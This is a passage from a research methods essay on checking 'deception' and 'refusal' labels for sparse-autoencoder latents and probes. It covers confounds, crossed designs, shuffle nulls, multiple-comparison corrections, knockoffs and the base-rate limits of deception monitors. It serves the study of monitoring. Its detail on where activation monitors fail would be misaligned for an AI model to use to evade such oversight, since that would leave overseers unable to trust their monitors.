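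This suggests that the standard direction, which Arditi and colleagues took from the template tokens, represents refusal more than harm. The difference of means at the end of the instruction is a better candidate for harm. In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' slides. If alarming words led the model to wrongly refuse some requests, the grouping of those requests also counts against an explanation based only on such words. But the clusters could still reflect differences in topic between harmful and harmless requests.

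The label "harm" may also be too general. In a post about the work, Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report on another family of models, also found that subcategories of harm don't share a single direction.

### Steering shows an effect on refusal

Arditi and colleagues had better evidence than a classification score, because adding their direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". So the direction must include something that affects refusal. But the answer could mean either that the model came to treat yoga as harmful or that it started to refuse and then wrote a reason to match.

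If the direction were the sum of parts for alarming words, topic and refusing, and only the refusing part affected the reply, steering would still cause refusals, even if that part were the smallest. Arditi and colleagues also chose the direction for its effect on refusal. This supports saying that the direction causes refusal, but not that it represents harm. They acknowledge that its meaning is unclear and that it could stand for "harm" or "danger".

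Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two explanations predict different answers. After each instruction, they asked whether the prompt could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model therefore had to report harm with a word that normally signals agreement. When they steered harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction, the model switched from "No" to "Certainly", but when they steered along the refusal direction, it generally kept answering "No".

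The switch to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents harm rather than alarming words or topic, because making an instruction look more like a request about bombs could also change the answer. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" was already the right answer and a push towards refusing might also produce that word. The model could have come to represent the instruction as harmful and still answered "No". Zhao and colleagues told a reader of their post that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description.

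In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 refusal directions from prompts with different reasons for refusal, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too incomplete to answer and questions that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between directions were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The differences between directions could come from the topics of the prompts as well as from the kinds of refusal.

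The similarities also don't prove that the directions share a component for refusal, because ten of the 11 directions were computed with the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two kinds of refused prompt and for the harmless pool are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions then meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even if the refused prompts have nothing special in common.

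Steering does show that the directions have something in common. Joad and colleagues tested them on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. After strong steering along any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the benign ones. The direction from incomplete questions, which involve no harm, caused refusals nearly as often as the one from hate speech. Causing refusals is therefore poor evidence that a direction represents harm. The wording of the refusals was more informative, because directions from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while those from harmful requests produced moral judgements or warnings.

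Joad and colleagues also looked for SAE latents related to refusal. They chose latents that fired more often on harmful prompts the model refused than on benign prompts it answered, which again combines harm with refusal. Some of these latents ranked highly for many kinds of refusal. A language model labelled several of them as about harm when the prompts came from one dataset and as about the refusing model's limited abilities when the prompts came from another.

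## How to control a deception or refusal label

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE with 16,384 latents on a chat model and compares their activations on deceptive and honest replies. One latent is far more active on the deceptive replies, its top-activating examples are all lies, and a language model labels it "deception". The cases so far suggest many other things the latent could be responding to. The steps below check for most of them, and they work the same way for probes and directions, and for labels such as "refusal".

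### The claim and its rivals

A deception or refusal label could be a claim about one dataset, about new replies or about how the model works, so the researcher should write the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false, such as "the latent fires when the model writes something it believes to be untrue in order to mislead the user". This wording also suggests test cases, such as honest mistakes, fiction and games that reward wrong answers. These all contain false statements, but the latent should not fire on them if the claim is true.

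The researcher should also list every confound, meaning any property that differs between the deceptive and honest replies and that the network could plausibly represent. For deception, these include an instruction to lie, a persona, an improbable answer, disobedience, length, position, format and the source of the text. Vocabulary belongs on the list for almost any safety label. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that safety datasets contain unusually many openly negative words, such as "steal", and more near-duplicates than equally large samples of mathematics problems. A hundred near-duplicates of one lie provide little more evidence than a single version.

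A list like this can guide data collection. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the researchers varied the language, length, tone and style of their training conversations. They then trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the others. None of the four properties had a significant effect on accuracy.

### What the text alone predicts

The easiest check is to train a text-only classifier with the same training labels and test set as the latent or probe. If the classifier does just as well, the result can be explained without the label "deception".

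Many safety datasets fail this check. Wu and Wei (2026) examined 26 public ones in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. Fourteen were suitable for scoring a word-count classifier, which had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on each.

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) describes a test set meant to distinguish dangerous practical help from harmless discussion of the same security topic. Erramilli discarded the set because a text classifier and a linear probe both solved it, even when the test examples came from a family of topics absent from training. Erramilli notes that adding more examples of the same kind would not have fixed the problem.

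The probe for high-stakes conversations beat the best word-based classifier, with a mean AUROC of 0.916 on six outside datasets. The researchers had removed training examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label. Even so, the probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes until they deleted the word "emergency".

Erramilli also recommends comparing the probe with the model's own answer. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B had to judge whether a request, such as deleting a file, went beyond the user's permissions. A probe on its activations separated forbidden from permitted requests perfectly. But when both were weighted by the seriousness of the request, the model's scores for its two possible answers led to better decisions about what to block than the probe's scores did. For the imagined latent, the equivalent check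 is to ask the model whether its reply was honest.

### Crossing the reply with the facts

A crossed design can make the words useless as a clue. Suppose the model reads a delivery record and then reports to a customer. The record shows either a full delivery or one with half the goods missing, and the report states one or the other:

| | Report: "Everything arrived" | Report: "Half is missing" |
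|---|---|---|
| Record shows a full delivery | Honest | Deceptive |
| Record shows half missing | Deceptive | Honest |

Each record and each report appears once in an honest cell and once in a deceptive one. A classifier that adds up one weight per word has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the four cells, whatever the weights, because the label depends on the combination of record and report.

Erramilli used this idea for permissions. Both prompts in a pair request the same operation on the same file, but only one grants access to it. Wu and Wei paired the same content with a policy clause it violates and with one it does not, so a probe that detects only harmful content cannot separate the two cases.

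The delivery design leaves one obvious confound, because the deceptive reports disagree with the record and the honest ones agree with it. The researcher can add honest reports that contradict the record, for example because a later message says the record is out of date. Adding deceptive reports that agree with an outdated record would then cover every combination of honesty and agreement.

When a concept consists of certain words, the researcher can balance only the other words. Wu and Wei had Claude write a harmless version of each harmful request, keeping as many words as possible. For instance, in a request about printing at home, "twenty pound notes" became "stage money notes". While Claude wrote, a program counted the words that appeared in only one member of a pair. Once a word had appeared in 30 more harmful requests than harmless ones, later pairs had to use it in the harmless request,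 and vice versa.

This was only partly successful. Afterward, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. Further editing reduced the difference to 7,377, out of about 520,000 pairs. Another of their datasets pairs true statements with false ones that differ only in the answer, but a text classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.85 on statements about given names. The spelling of a full name often reveals the given name. Matched data therefore also need a text-only baseline.

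### Shuffling labels within groups

Existing datasets rarely contain every combination. The researcher can instead sort the replies into groups, or strata, that share a source, a system prompt and a length range, and shuffle the labels "deceptive" and "honest" only within each group. He et al. shuffled labels this way among words of similar frequency and length. If the model sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth in response to the same prompt, sampling many replies to that prompt produces an ideal group.

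Each shuffle gives a score that the latent could have reached without any link to deception inside the groups. The p-value after *B* shuffles is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

Here *k* is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one. The added 1 counts the real labels as one of the possible arrangements, so *p* cannot be zero. With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible *p* is 0.001.

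Small groups limit how low *p* can go. Ten prompts with one honest and one deceptive reply each allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements of the labels, so *p* cannot fall much below 0.001 however many shuffles the researcher runs. The researcher should also shuffle near-duplicates as a unit, because shuffling them separately makes the shuffled scores vary too little and the real score look more impressive than it is.

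### Properties that deception or refusal causes

More controls are not always better, because controlling for something the concept causes can remove the signal the researcher is looking for. This mistake is called over-control.

Suppose every refusal in a dataset contains a phrase such as "I can't help", and no other reply does. To rule out a latent that merely recognises the phrase, a researcher might shuffle the labels separately among replies that contain it and replies that don't. All the replies in each group have the same label, so shuffling changes nothing. All *B* shuffled scores equal the real one, and *p* is (1 + *B*)/(*B* + 1) = 1 even for a latent that tracks refusal perfectly.

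Erramilli had a similar problem with the discarded test set. Vocabulary distinguished dangerous help from harmless discussion in that set, so removing the directions related to vocabulary from the activations also removed the difference between the two. The loss of signal was therefore not evidence that the probe had detected only words.

Selecting replies by a consequence of deception can also create a false association. Suppose half of all replies are deceptive and half, independently, are evasive in tone. A judge flags every reply that is deceptive, evasive or both, and the researcher studies only the flagged ones. All the honest replies in this sample are evasive, but only half of the deceptive ones are, so a latent for evasive language would appear to detect honesty.

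Timing helps researchers decide what to control for. The system prompt, the question and the source of the text all exist before the model replies, so deception in the reply can't have caused them, and researchers should usually control for them. The wording of the reply comes with the deception or after it, so it may be a consequence of it. Length can be either a confound or a consequence, and matching on it has its own drawbacks. In such cases, researchers should report the result with and without the control.

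Researchers can write new examples to test whether a deception latent responds only to wording. Honest replies in evasive language and deceptive replies in plain language separate deception from evasive wording. A refusal latent should fire when the model declines without a stock phrase, but not when it quotes "I can't help" from a novel.

### Screening 16,384 latents

The imagined latent was chosen as the best of 16,384, and the null has to account for that selection. If none of the latents has anything to do with deception, about 16 will still have a p-value of 0.001 or less, since 16,384 × 0.001 = 16.4. A language model asked to describe those latents will still produce a description for each one.

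Janik and Sankaran (2022), in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, compare the search for concepts with the search for genes that cause a disease. Geneticists test thousands of genes and expect nearly all to be irrelevant, so they control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those they report. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For *J* latents and a rate of *α*:

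1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the *j*-th p-value with *jα*/*J*.
3. Find the last p-value that is no higher than its threshold, and accept that latent and all those before it.

If the procedure accepts 40 latents at a 5% false discovery rate, the p-value threshold is 40 × 0.05/16,384, or about 0.00012. About two of the 16,384 latents would fall below it by chance, which is 5% of the 40 accepted. The procedure controls this rate if the latents are independent, and also under some common kinds of dependence.

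Combining the procedure with shuffling takes a lot of computation. To accept a single latent at 5%, the procedure requires a p-value of at most 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. The lowest possible p-value from *B* shuffles is 1/(*B* + 1), so the researcher needs at least 327,679 shuffles. If 40 latents pass together, 8,191 shuffles can be enough, but the researcher doesn't know in advance how many will pass.

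Using the null distribution of the maximum takes much less computation. After each shuffle, the researcher scores all 16,384 latents and keeps only the highest score. A latent passes at the 5% level if its real score exceeds at least 95% of these maxima, using the same formula for *p*. This comparison already accounts for searching all the latents, so it needs no further correction or extremely small p-values. In principle 19 shuffles are enough, though 999 give a more stable threshold.

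| Method | What it limits to 5% | Fewest shuffles to accept one latent |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni (divide 0.05 by 16,384) | The chance of any false label | 327,679 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | The expected share of false labels | 327,679 |
| Maximum over all latents | The chance of any false label | 19 |

The model has to process the text only once, because shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged. With 999 shuffles, the researcher calculates about 16 million scores, compared with 5.4 billion for 327,679 shuffles. The maximum also accounts for latents that fire together, because each shuffle applies to all of them at once.

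The drawback is a strict threshold. If the shuffled scores are independent and normally distributed, a latent needs a score about 4.5 standard deviations above its average across shuffles, compared with 3.1 for an uncorrected p-value threshold of 0.001. The scores must also be on a common scale. Measures such as lift vary most for latents that rarely fire, so those latents would supply nearly all the maxima and set the threshold too high for the others. Dividing each latent's score by its own standard deviation across shuffles reduces this problem.

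Janik and Sankaran describe another method that takes little compute, the local false discovery rate. It assumes that most candidates are unrelated to the concept, estimates the null distribution from the bulk of the real scores, and accepts candidates whose scores are far out in the tails. They tried it on 500 random directions in a small artificial classifier. The method needs no shuffles, but a latent that responds strongly to a confound will also be in the tails.

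### Repeating every choice

Researchers usually search over more than the latents. If they also tried SAEs at four layers and two ways of averaging over tokens, there were 131,072 candidates, and each shuffle must search all of them before keeping the maximum. Noël's results for evaluation awareness show how much the choice of layer alone can contribute.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables. For each of four prediction tasks, the researchers looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and exclusively to one category of medical diagnosis. They multiplied each p-value to account for every pair of neuron and category in the search. The best pair was significant in only two tasks. In a third, the chosen neuron had the strongest association with transport accidents of all 2,304 neurons. That rank is not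 evidence in itself, because some neuron has to come first, and the neuron's corrected p-value was 1.00.

Some choices are hard to repeat a thousand times, such as reading the examples and discarding latents that look uninteresting. In that case, the researcher can make all the choices on one part of the data and test the single chosen latent on another. This test needs no correction and only a few hundred shuffles, as long as the two parts share no prompts or near-duplicates.

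### Knockoffs

Model-X knockoffs replace the shuffled labels with artificial latents. For each real latent, the researcher generates a knockoff, a random column of numbers with two properties. First, swapping any of the real latents with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, so a knockoff has the same correlations with the other latents as its original does. Second, given the real latents, the knockoffs provide no further information about the label.

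The researcher then trains one classifier on the real latents and the knockoffs together. With a linear classifier, each latent *j* gets the statistic

*W*ⱼ = |weight of latent *j*| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a latent adds nothing to what the other latents reveal about the label, *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with *W* ≤ −*t* is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones have *W* ≥ *t*. To keep the false discovery rate at *q*, the researcher uses the smallest *t* for which

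(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied this method to an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The method needs more texts than latents, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of the 32,768 latents. With *q* at 0.1, the procedure selected 129 of the 512 (25.2%). One selected latent was active on 74% of the sentences and another on 5%.

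A latent can fail the test because the test lacked power or because another latent carries the same information, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of latents represent noise or spurious correlations does not follow. The method also relies on irrelevant latents having negative *W* values about half the time, which weakens Enkhbayar's suggestion that the latents with the most negative values encode misleading patterns. The method's guarantee is only approximate here because the knockoffs came from a Gaussian model, and SAE latents are zero on most texts.

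Knockoffs would not show whether the imagined latent's label is correct either. They test whether a latent adds to what the other latents predict about the label in a given dataset. If all the lies in that dataset came from role-play, a latent for role-play could pass. The numerator of the formula is also never below 1, so any selection must include at least ten latents when *q* is 0.1 and at least twenty when it is 0.05. If only one or two latents represent deception, the procedure may select nothing. A researcher who keeps only the most active latents might also discard a latent for something as rare as deception before the test begins.

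### Choosing a null

For the imagined latent, the main questions and the comparisons that answer them are:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does the latent differ at all between the two sets of replies? | Shuffle all the labels |
| Does it still differ when the prompt, source and length are the same? | Shuffle the labels within groups |
| Does it add to what the words predict? | Train a text-only classifier |
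| Could the search have found a score this high by luck? | Keep the maximum over all latents after each shuffle |
| Did the model's training contribute? | Repeat the search on a network with random weights |
| Does removing this latent have a special effect? | Remove latents with the same firing rate |

A latent can pass one comparison and fail another. If its score beats a full shuffle but not a shuffle within prompts, it distinguishes the prompts, and "instruction to lie" may be a better label. If its score beats both shuffles but a random network contains an equally good latent, it may detect these lies, but probably by recognising particular words.

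Some of these comparisons can be combined. For the hypothetical latent, I would shuffle labels within groups and record the maximum score after each shuffle, which tests both the listed confounds and the search. The text-only classifier and the random network need separate runs.

### New sources and interventions

Shuffling within a dataset cannot reveal a confound that all its deceptive replies share. If every lie comes from the delivery scenario, the latent might respond to false claims about goods rather than to deception in general. The researcher should therefore hold out whole sources, for example by choosing the latent on delivery reports and testing it on sales conversations and a game. Wu and Wei kept each pair together when splitting their data, and excluded whole relations, such as "was buried in", from the factual statements used for training.

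The test should use a threshold fixed in advance, because a probe can have a good AUROC on a new source even when its threshold doesn't work there. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. In Erramilli's permissions test, the probe had an AUROC of 1.000 within each of four groups of requests, but its scores were on a different scale in each group. With one threshold for all four, 63% of the interventions went to a single group.

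Showing that the model uses the latent requires an intervention, and the crossed design makes the predictions specific. If the latent produces deception, strengthening it should make the model report missing goods after a full delivery and a full delivery when goods are missing. A latent for good news would instead push the model towards "everything arrived" in both cases. In situations where the model lies without being told to, weakening the latent should reduce lying more than weakening other latents that fire about as often and as strongly. The answers must also stay coherent. A null result is weaker evidence, because other latents can compensate.

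A latent used only for monitoring doesn't need to pass this test. It can still flag deception that it accompanies but doesn't cause, as long as it isn't labeled as a cause.

### One deceptive reply in 10,000

Even a label that passes every test can be wrong most of the time in use. Suppose that one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and that the latent fires on 90% of deceptive replies and 1% of honest ones. A million replies then give:

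| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged replies, or 0.9%, are deceptive. The latent is still very informative, with a lift of 89, but a "deception" label on a flagged reply would almost always mislead the reader. Refusals are more common, so a refusal latent with the same error rates would be right much more often. If 5% of replies were refusals, 83% of its flags would be correct.

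These error rates are optimistic for current probes. The best probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* detected 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The paper suggests using probes as a first filter and having a larger model check what they flag. If that model also caught 90% of lies and raised false alarms on 1% of honest replies, 81 lies and about 100 honest replies would remain flagged, so 45% of the alarms would be correct. This assumes that the probe's errors are unrelated to the larger model's. If both flag role-play as deception, the second check will remove far fewer false alarms.

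For half of the latent's flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%. The researcher would need about 33,000 independent honest replies to be 95% confident that the rate is that low, even if none of them triggered a false alarm. Those replies should resemble ordinary use, because the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the mix of texts, as Tsatsos's two sets of harmless prompts showed.

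Balanced test sets can also hide differences between monitors. Erramilli compared ways of finding programs with hidden backdoors when a reviewer could inspect only 2% of submissions. When half the programs had backdoors, every program that the activation probe or the text classifier selected for review had one. When 1% had backdoors, the probe missed an average of 2.7 backdoored programs and the text classifier missed 9.1.

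A published safety label should therefore come with:

- the claim as a testable sentence, the definition of the concept, and who or what judged the examples;
- the sources of the positive and negative examples, and the known differences between them;
- the scores of a text-only classifier and of the model's own answer on the same test set;
- the number of latents, layers and settings in the search, the null, and the number of shuffles;
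- the confounds that the null preserved, and any properties left uncontrolled because the concept may cause them;
- the results for each unseen source at one fixed threshold;
- the detection rate, the false-alarm rate on ordinary use with the number of replies behind it, and the expected share of correct flags at a stated base rate;
- the result of an intervention with matched controls, or a statement that the label makes no causal claim.

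The label should be no broader than these results. If the imagined latent passed on delivery reports and sales conversations but failed on the game, and nobody had tested an intervention, "active when the model misreports facts to customers" would be a more accurate label than "deception".
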